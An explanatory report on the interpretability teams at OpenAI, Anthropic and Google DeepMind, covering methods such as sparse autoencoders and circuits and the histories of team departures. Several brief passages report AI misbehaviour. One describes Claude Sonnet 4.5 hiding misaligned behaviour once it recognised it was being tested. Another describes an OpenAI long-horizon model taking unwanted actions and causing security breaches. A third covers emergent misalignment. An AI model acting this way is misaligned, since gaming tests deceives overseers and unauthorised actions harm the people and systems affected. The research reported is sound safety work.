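# Interpretability teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and how far the field depends on them

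## What interpretability is and how a field can depend on a company

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. The models, which include the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks, large systems of simple numerical units called neurons that are joined by weighted connections. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the researcher Neel Nanda, said that the field's main branch had grown from a handful of people to hundreds in five years. Much of the best-known work since about 2018 has come from small teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and these companies can move, shrink or redirect the teams at short notice.

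OpenAI develops ChatGPT and the GPT models that run it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, develops Claude. By late October 2026 it had filed for a public sale of shares, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops Gemini as well as Gemma, a family of smaller models whose weights anyone may download. All three are frontier laboratories, meaning companies that train the most capable models. The Axios column *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that every frontier laboratory now has a team working out what its own AI is doing.

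### Why a trained network is hard to read

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so they can trace a puzzling behaviour to an instruction that somebody typed. Neural networks have no such instructions. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes how engineers choose the design, the data and the training rule, and training then adjusts billions of weights until the model performs its task. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's description of these systems as "grown more than they are built".

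A network can learn a method that no person would have guessed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a long review of the field, gives the example of a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where ten plus four makes two. The network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. The review also mentions image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a model scores well until someone shows it a fish in water, and its score alone doesn't reveal the problem.

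Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and reading that text is the easiest check available. OpenAI considers it useful at present but says that relying on it fully would be brittle. Amodei objects that questioning a system that may be deceptive is a little like asking a man whether he is a terrorist. Interpretability researchers therefore study the numbers inside the model.

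Mechanistic interpretability is the branch in which researchers try to work out, part by part, the computations a network performs. In one approach, which Sharkey and colleagues call reverse engineering, researchers break the network into simpler components, form a hypothesis about what each component does, and test that hypothesis. They can also start with a concept that interests them, such as deception, and search the network for whatever corresponds to it.

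### The basic terms

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input. They change with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. At a given layer, for example, the word "Dallas" produces a different long list of numbers than "Paris" does.

A feature is a concept or property that a model represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular pattern across many of them. Amodei mentions that one of Anthropic's models has a feature for genres of music that express discontent.

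A circuit is a set of connected parts of a model that together carry out an identifiable computation. When a user asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with a "capital" feature to activate "Austin". OpenAI found a smaller circuit, which it could test more strictly, in a model it had trained on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. This circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in an early layer detect the opening quotation mark and whether it is single or double, and a later step copies that information to the end of the string. The circuit still worked when the team removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task when the team deleted the circuit's few connections.

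Early researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept. Some neurons in image models did, such as a car detector Amodei describes that responded to wheel detectors firing below it. But most neurons in language models respond to many unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. For example, two neurons can store three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart in the plane and the features seldom occur together.

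A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect whether a property is present. For example, they could collect the activations from a thousand harmful requests and a thousand harmless ones, train a probe to tell them apart, and run it on each new request. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations, so a successful probe does not show that the model uses the property to reach its answer.

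Steering tests that more directly, since it changes a model's behaviour by adding to or subtracting from its activations. Anthropic's "Golden Gate Claude" was a version of Claude with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up, and it brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

### The sparse autoencoder

If the superposition hypothesis is right, reading neurons one at a time will not work, and researchers need to recover the overlapping directions. The dominant method in 2024 was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set.

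Write x for the list of activations at one point in the model. An encoder turns x into a much longer list f, with one entry for each feature in the set, and most entries should be zero. A decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each in proportion to its entry in f, to give a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both parts to make this quantity small, on average over many inputs:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

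The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones, which pushes the autoencoder to leave nothing out. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes it to use as few features as possible for each input. S(f) is either the number of active features or the sum of their sizes. (If it is the sum of sizes, the designer must also fix the length of the decoder's directions. Otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking every entry in f and lengthening the directions to compensate.) The constant λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Suppose one description of an input uses 20 features and leaves an error of 1.0, while another uses 5 and leaves an error of 1.5. If S(f) counts features, the totals are 3.0 and 2.0 when λ is 0.1, so training favors the shorter description. When λ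 is 0.01, the totals are 1.2 and 1.55, so it favors the longer one.

Researchers want a true and readable account of the model, which neither term measures. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers ran GPT-4 on reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The sparsity term can also distort features. An autoencoder can use one fewer feature for the word "elephant" if its "elephant" feature also covers the fact that the word begins with "e". The feature for words beginning with "e" then fails to activate on "elephant". Scale is another difficulty. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

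### Five channels of dependence

An anchor is an organisation that a field relies on for people, money and computing power, model access, tools, or its choice of questions. The field may rely heavily on a company for one of these and hardly at all for another.

A field can depend on a company first for its people. That supply could change abruptly if the company dismissed researchers, moved its team to product work or ended a training scheme such as the Anthropic Fellows Program. Through that program, Kola Ayonrinde led the work on a tool for reading a model's intermediate concepts, described in Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), *Circuits Updates*. Evidence of this dependence would appear in author lists and affiliations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has 29 authors, of whom five give Anthropic or Google DeepMind as their affiliation and none gives OpenAI. These counts don't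 measure each company's share of the field, since six of the authors came from Apollo Research, the nonprofit that led the review. Author lists are better at showing movement between organisations. Bilal Chughtai was at Apollo when the review appeared in January 2025, and by December his name was on the Google DeepMind team's statement of strategy, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda, Engels and colleagues. Dan Mossing's name is on OpenAI's sparse-circuits work of November 2025 and, six months later, on an Anthropic paper, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

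Some interpretability research takes a lot of money and computing power. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters to produce Gemma Scope 2, a set of sparse autoencoders and related tools for its Gemma 3 models, according to figures quoted in Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. Few universities could do the same. But Amodei points out that researchers can study many parts of the subject without huge computing resources. Companies also put money into outside groups. Anthropic invests in interpretability startups, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported talks between OpenAI and one such startup, Goodfire, about an acquisition or partnership. A company that lost interest could cut its team's share of computing power or stop investing. Outsiders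 would see the drop in investment in funding announcements, but they would probably notice the internal cut only indirectly, when the team published papers on smaller models.

White-box access is permission to inspect a model's weights and activations as well as its outputs. The companies largely keep this access to themselves for their commercial models, and some experiments are impossible for researchers who can only send prompts. Nanda and colleagues recount that Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used white-box access to subtract the direction for that recognition from the activations, and misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8% of cases.

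Access could change abruptly if a company cancelled an agreement, narrowed its terms, or released a new generation of models without public weights. People outside the company would keep their copies of older weights, so the loss would grow as those models aged. Evidence of this risk would be in the access terms, which outside evaluators sometimes publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the reviewers, who work at the evaluation nonprofit METR, relied solely on an internal company report and that Anthropic could veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers expected different terms in future.

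Tools and open releases let outsiders build on work they could not have afforded to do themselves. The public website Neuronpedia hosts Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) and Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into readable text. The companies also keep some tools private. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, but the trained versions they made public are for other developers' open models. If a company stopped releasing tools, the old ones would still work on the models they were built for, and the first sign would be a new generation of models with no tools released for it. Release dates and code repositories are good evidence of such a change, but finding out whether it harmed outside research would require checking which tools outside papers use.

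A company's influence on which questions a field studies is the hardest kind of dependence to measure. *Zoom In*, an early essay on circuits, described a field without "a shared sense of how to evaluate work in interpretability", though that was before most of today's researchers had joined it. Where there is no agreed standard, a well-known team's example has a good deal of influence. One commenter on the Google DeepMind statement complained that mechanistic interpretability had been "so dominant for years" and blamed a culture of genius worship. If a leading team suddenly announced that it no longer believed in its programme, a matching shift in the subjects of outside papers would be evidence of dependence. Even a close match could mislead, because outside researchers may have reached the same conclusion on their own from the same disappointing results.

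### Closure, departure and change of direction

A team can close, its members can leave together, or it can stay and change direction. In each case, outsiders mostly see a familiar line of papers stop, but the consequences for the field are very different.

When a company closes a team, the members scatter and their unpublished work stays behind, unused. When researchers leave together, their employer may lose far more than the field does. Olah and others continued to work on interpretability after they left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2021, although people who leave in this way lose their old employer's models and computers and have to find replacements. When a team changes direction, it keeps its staff, budget and access, and the field loses only the company's share of one research programme. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it was moving from reverse-engineering networks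 as completely as possible to using simpler methods on present safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a comparable change at Anthropic a year later.

Author lists usually show whether a team was closed, left together or changed direction. After a closure, its members publish separately or not at all. After a joint departure, they publish together under a new affiliation. After a change of direction, they keep their affiliation but publish on other topics. Dates need more care because both announcements describe a shift that had taken place over the preceding year. Comparing the number of papers before and after the announcement will therefore count some of the new work as "before".

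Several kinds of evidence bear on how much the field would lose. Case histories can show what became of a line of work after a team moved or turned away from it, but there are few cases, and much of the information comes from the companies themselves. Counts of researchers, money and papers give the companies' share of the field at a given date. A large share is a reason for concern, but it does not show whether others would take up the work. The experiments that preceded the changes of direction help to separate a company's change of mind from a scientific result that every group would have had to face. Access terms show what outsiders may do today and who can withdraw the permission. Older company laboratories offer a longer record, including what happened to their fields once the parent company lost interest, but it is hard to decide how closely they resemble AI companies. A simple model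 can combine this evidence and show which assumptions most affect the size of the loss, but it cannot supply the probability that a company will change its mind.

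## Case history: the first OpenAI team and the 2021 move to Anthropic

Chris Olah led interpretability research at OpenAI until he left to help found Anthropic in 2021. The author lists of papers from 2020 to 2022 give no evidence that his whole team went with him. Seven people recur as authors on the OpenAI team's papers, and only Olah is also an author on Anthropic's first two.

### From Google Brain to the Clarity team

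Olah left university at 18 without a degree and later received a Thiel Fellowship, which supported his independent work, according to the encyclopedia entry *Chris Olah*. An unsigned set of slides on the field's history, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, dates his first internship at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, to 2014. He worked with Alexander Mordvintsev on DeepDream, a program that alters a photograph so that it activates chosen parts of an image-recognition network more strongly. In 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published *Feature Visualization*, which turned this idea into a research method in which a researcher picks a neuron, has a program adjust an image until the neuron fires strongly, and examines what appears in the image.

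*Feature Visualization* appeared in Distill, an online journal for interactive articles that Olah had co-founded. Just over a year after its formal launch, the journal reported that it had reached more than a million readers and that its papers averaged 23 citations each (Distill, 2018).

Olah joined OpenAI in 2018, according to the slides, and that year he began trying to explain neurons by their weights. A feature visualisation can show that a neuron responds to wheels, while the weights show how the network detects them. According to the contribution notes in *Zoom In*, Gabriel Goh extended this work, and Nick Cammarata then applied it to larger and deeper circuits with advice and mentorship from Olah. Schubert analysed neurons that respond to a boundary between smooth and finely detailed areas. Schubert, Cammarata, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter built tools. By March 2020 the group was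 called the Clarity team, and all six listed OpenAI as their affiliation. Several people besides Olah therefore knew how to do the work before he left.

Their main publication was the Circuits thread, a series of nine articles in Distill. The home page of Anthropic's later *Transformer Circuits Thread* dates the series from March 2020 to April 2021. The project aimed to explain each neuron and its connections in InceptionV1, a publicly available image-recognition network with about 10,000 neurons. Outsiders could suggest articles and discuss the work in the journal's open Slack workspace, which had more than 600 people by January 2021, according to *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021).

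### How InceptionV1 detects a car

Neuron 4c:447 in InceptionV1 responds to cars. The announcement of OpenAI's *Microscope*, a public catalogue of neurons, traces this response to two neurons in the previous layer, one that responds to wheels (4b:373) and one that responds to windows (4b:237).

An image network applies the same neuron at every position in the picture. At each position the car neuron receives the wheel and window activations from a small grid of neighbouring positions, and each square of the grid has its own weight for wheels and its own weight for windows. The neuron multiplies every activation by its weight, adds the results, and outputs zero if the total is negative:

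car = max(0, Σ uᵢ · wheelᵢ + Σ vᵢ · windowᵢ + other inputs)

Here i runs over the squares of the grid, uᵢ is the weight for a wheel at square i, and vᵢ is the weight for a window there. The Clarity team found that the neuron responds to wheels at the bottom of the grid and windows at the top.

An example shows why the arrangement matters. Suppose a wheel counts for 2 in the bottom row and −1 in the top row, and a window counts for 2 in the top row and −1 in the bottom row. A window above a wheel gives a total of 4. The same car upside down gives −2, so the neuron outputs zero. A lone wheel in the bottom row gives 2. Someone who has read the weights can predict all three results before running the network. They can also predict the effect of changing a weight, which was the test Olah and his co-authors proposed for any claim about a circuit.

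The team ran its most demanding test on simpler neurons, which respond to curved lines. Olah and Cammarata set the weights of an artificial version by hand, using only their account of how the circuit works. Cammarata and colleagues then showed synthetic curves to both versions, and the artificial neurons responded roughly as the natural ones did across a range of radii and orientations. The thread contains no such reconstruction of the car circuit, so the evidence for that circuit is weaker.

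In the car circuit, the team also found a serious problem, which it named superposition. InceptionV1 has a clean car neuron in layer 4c, but in the next layer it spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. This makes the weights much harder to read, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships.

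### Microscope and the multimodal neurons

OpenAI released Microscope in April 2020 (InfoQ, 2020). It held pictures of what excites every neuron in the important layers of eight or nine well-known vision models (OpenAI's announcement gives both figures). Making such pictures for a whole network could take hundreds of hours of processor time, and OpenAI wanted to keep the field open to people with little computing power. With Microscope, a researcher who doubted the claim about 4c:447 could look the neuron up in seconds. The models and the software that made the pictures were already public, so outsiders could in principle have rebuilt the catalogue without OpenAI.

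The team's last large project at OpenAI studied CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained to match images with text. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that some of CLIP's neurons respond to the same idea in several forms. One fires for a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man.

The discovery exposed a weakness in the model. A neuron for finance responded to both piggy banks and a string of dollar signs, and the researchers used the dollar signs to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. An attacker could also fool CLIP with handwritten words, which required only pen and paper.

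CLIP could often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the team found no San Francisco neuron. OpenAI suggested that the model stored this information as a direction or in some more complex form. The company added one version of CLIP to Microscope and released the weights of two versions.

Goh led this project. Alec Radford, who had developed CLIP, advised him every week. Olah mentored each member of the team and wrote the part on neurons for geographical regions.

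### Who left and who stayed

The CLIP article came out on 4 March 2021, when the team was already breaking up. Its byline lists Carter at Observable, a data-visualisation company, and gives no affiliation for Olah or Schubert. In December, Anthropic published its first interpretability paper on language models, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Transformers are the type of network behind current language models. The follow-up, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), appeared the following March. The table traces the six people who wrote *Zoom In* and Chelsea Voss, who joined them on later Circuits articles.

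| Researcher | *Zoom In*, March 2020 | Goh and colleagues, March 2021 | Anthropic's papers of December 2021 and March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | OpenAI | No affiliation given | Author of both |
| Nick Cammarata | OpenAI | OpenAI | Author of neither |
| Gabriel Goh | OpenAI | OpenAI | Author of neither |
| Michael Petrov | OpenAI | OpenAI | Author of neither |
| Chelsea Voss | Not an author | OpenAI | Author of neither |
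| Shan Carter | OpenAI | Observable | Author of neither |
| Ludwig Schubert | OpenAI | No affiliation given | Author of neither |

Two other people contributed to the Circuits thread, Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim, and neither is on the Anthropic papers.

A name's absence from the Anthropic papers is fairly strong evidence, though not proof, that the person worked elsewhere. The papers have 25 and 26 authors, including people who mainly trained models or ran the computing cluster, so an experienced circuits researcher on the staff would very probably have been listed too. Carter had joined Anthropic by April 2024, when its *Circuits Updates* included a notice recruiting interpretability researchers with Carter's name next to Olah's. The bylines do not show where Schubert went.

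Olah, who led the Clarity team, moved to Anthropic, but at least four of the team's seven members were still at OpenAI after Anthropic was founded. The people who left OpenAI with him came mostly from other parts of the company. They included Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, whom the Clarity team had thanked in *Zoom In* for their support and comments. Olah then formed a new group. Elhage and colleagues credit the ideas in its first paper mainly to a year of conversations and experiments among Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson, Neel Nanda and Olah. Olsson had also come from OpenAI, but she, Elhage and Nanda had not written for the Circuits thread.

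The two groups stayed in contact. Elhage and colleagues thanked Goh, Cammarata and Voss for their support, comments and the conversations behind the work. In July 2021 Olah and Cammarata, by then at different companies, were two of the four people who drafted a joint statement on the future of Distill. This contact limited the damage to the field, since people on each side could still pass on what they had learned together.

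### The reported reasons for the split

The Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the split, reported in May 2021 that the wider departure followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in 2019. Matuschak, in *Anthropic AI*, pairs this report with remarks that two of the founders made in March 2022. Dario Amodei recalled that the group had been making a "focused bet" within a larger organisation on scaling, which means training ever larger models, combined with safety. They wanted an organisation that would make all its strategic decisions with that bet in mind. Daniela Amodei described the aim as building "steerable interpretable and reliable" AI systems.

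Interpretability was among the founders' hopes for the new company. None of these accounts describes a quarrel about it at OpenAI, or a refusal to give Olah's team people or computers. The Clarity team had thanked OpenAI for its institutional support in 2020, and the company published and promoted the CLIP work after Olah had left. The founders were speaking more than a year after the split, about a company they were still building, so their remarks are better evidence of what they wanted Anthropic to be than of what went wrong at OpenAI. On this evidence, OpenAI lost the head of its interpretability team through a dispute about the company as a whole, and its attitude to interpretability would have given outsiders little warning of his departure.

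### What stopped and what carried on

Work on vision circuits stopped first. No articles appeared in the Circuits thread after April 2021, and much of its plan was left unfinished. Olah and his co-authors had promised a full analysis of a four-layer circuit that recognises dogs' heads facing left or right, including a test in which they would edit its weights, but the thread never included one. They had also conjectured that different networks learn the same features and circuits, based on evidence they called anecdotal: a handful of simple features seen in several vision models.

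Distill paused regular publication on 2 July 2021. Its statement, which Olah and Cammarata helped draft, attributes the pause to burnout among the volunteer editors and doubts about whether to run a journal at all (Distill, 2021). Editors had sometimes spent 50 hours or more improving a single submitted article, and they had come to think that most authors would do better to publish their work themselves. The statement doesn't mention the split at OpenAI. Existing threads could continue, so the pause cannot explain why the Circuits articles had stopped in April.

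The loss of half the original team and Olah's change of subject are both likely causes of the end of the vision work. Amodei recalls that when he and Olah left to start Anthropic, they decided to apply interpretability to language. They might have made the same choice at OpenAI, which had released its large language model GPT-3 in 2020, so the move may not fully explain why the vision work ended.

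Elhage and colleagues presented their paper as an attempt to do for language models what the Circuits thread had done for InceptionV1. They adopted its vocabulary of features and circuits, and their new series followed Distill's practice of printing other researchers' comments and replications alongside some articles. They had to replace many of the methods, because transformers move information between words with components called attention heads, which InceptionV1 does not have. The Anthropic group started with models of at most two layers. They made much less progress with the neurons of language models, and they suspected the cause was superposition, the difficulty already seen in the car detector.

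Eight months passed between the last Circuits article and the first Anthropic paper. The research hardly paused, since the conversations behind that paper had been going on for about a year, but the group had to rebuild the infrastructure it had left behind at OpenAI. Elhage wrote Garcon, software for reading the activations of models of any size, and most of Anthropic's technical staff contributed to the systems for training models.

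The change of subject also tied the research more closely to the company hosting it. Anyone could download InceptionV1 and check the claim about the car neuron. Elhage and colleagues studied small models in their first paper, but their thinking had been guided by experiments on large models inside Anthropic, which outsiders could not repeat. The dependence was far from complete, since outside researchers later reproduced the general results about induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. Publication also moved from Distill, which its editors had valued as somewhere to publish that "isn't someone's home turf", to a site where Anthropic published its own team's work.

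The research programme survived the move from OpenAI, but Olah had advantages that few research leaders would have. He co-founded Anthropic and helped decide to make interpretability central to it. The company had announced $124 million in funding by May 2021, and colleagues who knew how to train large models had left OpenAI with him. A team leader without a new company to go to would have to persuade another laboratory to supply these resources, or continue with public models and much less computing power. The case also does not show what happens when a company closes a team outright, because four of Olah's colleagues kept their jobs at OpenAI, which was still publishing interpretability research in November 2025.

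## Case history: OpenAI after 2021

Two of the Clarity researchers who stayed at OpenAI, Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, worked on *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which the company published in May 2023. Michael Petrov and Chelsea Voss, who had also stayed, are not among its ten authors. According to its contribution notes, Cammarata had the initial idea and William Saunders came up with the scoring method. Saunders and Jeff Wu led the project. Wu and Leo Gao wrote the first version of OpenAI's core interpretability software, so the company apparently had to rebuild many of its tools for language models, as Olah's new group did at Anthropic.

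### GPT-4 explains the neurons of GPT-2

The Clarity team had studied neurons by hand, one at a time, which is impractical for a model with hundreds of thousands of them. Cammarata's idea was to have GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019 whose weights are public.

GPT-4 first read passages marked with a neuron's activation on each word and wrote a short explanation. One example, which The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes, was that the neuron fires on references to movies, characters and entertainment. GPT-4 then received only the explanation and predicted the neuron's activation on each word of a passage. A program compared those predictions with the real activations, mainly by computing their correlation:

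ρ = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

Here aᵢ is the real activation on word i, sᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. Suppose a neuron fires only on "film" in the sentence "The actor praised the film", with an activation of 8. If the explanation is "words for films", GPT-4 should predict 8 on the last word and zero elsewhere, and ρ is 1. If the explanation is "entertainment", GPT-4 may also predict 8 on "actor", and ρ drops to about 0.61. The score is therefore lower for explanations that are too broad, a fault that Gao noticed during the project.

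The team ran the procedure on all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. A little over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. GPT-4 did worse than human explainers, and the method worked less well on larger models. These results were discouraging for anyone hoping to explain a large model one neuron at a time.

Outside researchers soon tested the explanations more strictly. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), they checked whether a neuron fired on every text that mentioned the proposed concept and on no others. They also intervened on the neuron to see whether it carried the concept in the model's computation. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the interventions showed little or no causal effect.

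These researchers could run such a test because OpenAI had released the explanations, the viewing tools and the scoring code, as its post of the same title describes. OpenAI had already done the expensive step, running GPT-4 over every neuron. The code called models on OpenAI's paid service, but a researcher with another capable model could use that instead. In this respect, the field depended only mildly on OpenAI.

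### The Superalignment team and its dissolution

In July 2023, two months after the neuron project, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Both had co-written the neuron paper. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

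The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one and have it do most of the alignment work. To check the results, it proposed automated searches for bad behaviour and, through interpretability, for "problematic internals", meaning signs of trouble inside a model that its answers might not reveal. The neuron project was an early attempt at the second kind of search. In December 2023 OpenAI also offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers, including for work on interpretability.

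The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike announced their departures in mid-May 2024, and within days OpenAI confirmed that it had dissolved Superalignment and would spread the work across its other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised fifth of computing power. Outsiders had no way to check the figure OpenAI had announced, so they learned of the shortage only after the team was dissolved.

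As in 2021, the researchers lost their leaders in a dispute about the company's wider priorities, but this time the dispute also concerned the computing power they needed. Neither Leike's complaint nor Fortune's report was specifically about interpretability.

On 6 June 2024, three weeks after the dissolution, OpenAI published the team's main work on sparse autoencoders, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4*. It reported 16 million features, which the researchers hoped people would be able to interpret, and came with a paper, code and a viewer for the features. The work continued Gao's experiments in the 2023 project on directions in the activations as an alternative to single neurons.

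The paper has nine authors: Gao, Tom Dupré la Tour, Henk Tillman, Goh, Rajan Troll, Alec Radford, Sutskever, Leike and Wu. Sutskever and Leike had already left OpenAI. Leike had joined Anthropic in late May, and Sutskever announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, later in June. Wu had left by August, when Fortune published a former colleague's account of departures among OpenAI's safety staff, and Radford left at the end of the year.

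The 2023 paper has ten authors, six of whom are also on the 2024 paper. Of the other four, Saunders resigned in February 2024, and Steven Bills is named with Wu in Fortune's August account. Cammarata is now at Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools. Only Dan Mossing kept working on interpretability at OpenAI for a long time afterwards. John Schulman, the co-founder OpenAI had put in charge of alignment after Leike, also left for Anthropic in August.

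Outsiders could easily conclude that nothing was left of OpenAI's interpretability team. That December, *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes from David Bau's academic laboratory, credited the neuron paper to the "departed but not forgotten" team. Atkinson and Feucht were still teaching the team's method to students.

That description was premature, however. Gao, Dupré la Tour and Mossing appear on later interpretability papers from OpenAI, and the company released the largest of the unpublished results after closing the team. The closure could have done much more damage. A less visible loss to the field is the work that Wu, Bills and Leike would have done together if OpenAI had kept its promise to give them a fifth of its computing power.

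### Dan Mossing's team and the sparse models

OpenAI used its sparse autoencoders again in June 2025, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Miles Wang, Dupré la Tour, Mossing and others studied a failure in which a model trained to give wrong answers on one narrow subject starts to behave badly on many others. They compared the model's features before and after the training and found one, associated with morally dubious characters, that had become more active. Steering the model towards this feature produced the bad behaviour, and steering away reduced it. OpenAI was applying interpretability to a present safety problem six months before Google DeepMind's team announced that it would concentrate on such work.

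For the team's next publication, the November 2025 work on sparse circuits, the researchers trained new models with mostly zero weights instead of untangling a finished one. In these models they found small circuits, such as the one for closing quotation marks. The senior author was Mossing, whom MIT Technology Review described as the leader of OpenAI's mechanistic interpretability team (quoted in mishka_discord, 2025).

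The sparse-circuits paper had six authors. Gao, the first author, is the only person on all three of OpenAI's papers from 2023, 2024 and 2025. Four of the others, Achyuta Rajaram, Jacob Coxon, Soham Govande and Bowen Baker, had been on neither earlier paper. OpenAI had evidently recruited or reassigned people to the subject, but two researchers now had nearly all the experience from the earlier projects.

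In the Alignment Forum post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, writing as leogao (2025), said that sparse models are extremely expensive to train and run, so OpenAI would probably never use the method to build its most capable models directly. He wanted to produce a moderate-sized model that people could understand completely. He thought that such a model, if it were as capable as GPT-3, could help a great deal in developing a general theory of cognition. He told MIT Technology Review that this might take a few years.

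Gao and his co-authors reported difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, whereas GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. A sparse model might match GPT-3 with fewer weights, but nobody had shown how many fewer. To reduce the compute required, the team planned to train sparse models more efficiently and to extract sparse circuits from existing ordinary models.

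OpenAI described mechanistic interpretability as "less immediately useful" so far than reading a model's written reasoning, but valued it because a complete account of the computation would rest on fewer assumptions. It hoped both kinds of interpretability would help people oversee models and give early warning of unsafe behaviour. The Superalignment plan, which had a four-year deadline, had included the search for problematic internals as one of the checks on the automated researcher. By November 2025 the mechanistic work had become long-term basic science, and OpenAI was relying on written reasoning in the near term.

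OpenAI put that second approach to regular use. It later published a suite of tests for how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning, included results in the safety documents for models up to GPT-5.4, and released data and code so other developers could run the tests. This helps the wider field, and researchers can work on the approach without access to model weights. The approach also gives OpenAI a reason to treat mechanistic work as optional as long as models keep writing down informative reasoning.

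Mossing then appeared on the byline of Anthropic's May 2026 paper about natural language autoencoders. This strongly suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI had lost the head of its mechanistic team within six months of the team's most ambitious publication. If so, it was the third such loss in five years, after Olah in 2021 and Leike in 2024. The models from the sparse-circuits project remain public, along with code for running them and displaying their circuits. According to mishka_discord, the release did not include the code for training new models, so an outside group that wanted to continue the programme would have to reconstruct that code from the paper.

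### The incidents of 2026 and the approach to Goodfire

In the summer of 2026, its own models' behaviour gave OpenAI an urgent reason to want explanations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, described a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions of kinds that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests, began to monitor whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited use.

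In November, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's staff had scrambled during the summer to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke several times that summer with Goodfire, a startup in which Anthropic is an investor. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

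OpenAI did not buy Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable in another way. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a smaller arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which Goodfire and three other organisations would place researchers inside the company. Goodfire's researchers would examine the internals of OpenAI's models, chiefly to monitor and debug training runs. Their work would be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire would also publish findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

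#### Buying what it failed to keep

One reading is that OpenAI let its interpretability researchers go and then tried to buy them back. Cammarata's case is the best evidence for this. He wrote for the Circuits thread, stayed when Olah left, and started the 2023 neuron project. The Information reported that Altman was particularly interested in his work during the talks. The turnover on OpenAI's papers and Mossing's apparent move to Anthropic a few months earlier also fit this reading, since a company with a large and settled team would have needed Goodfire less.

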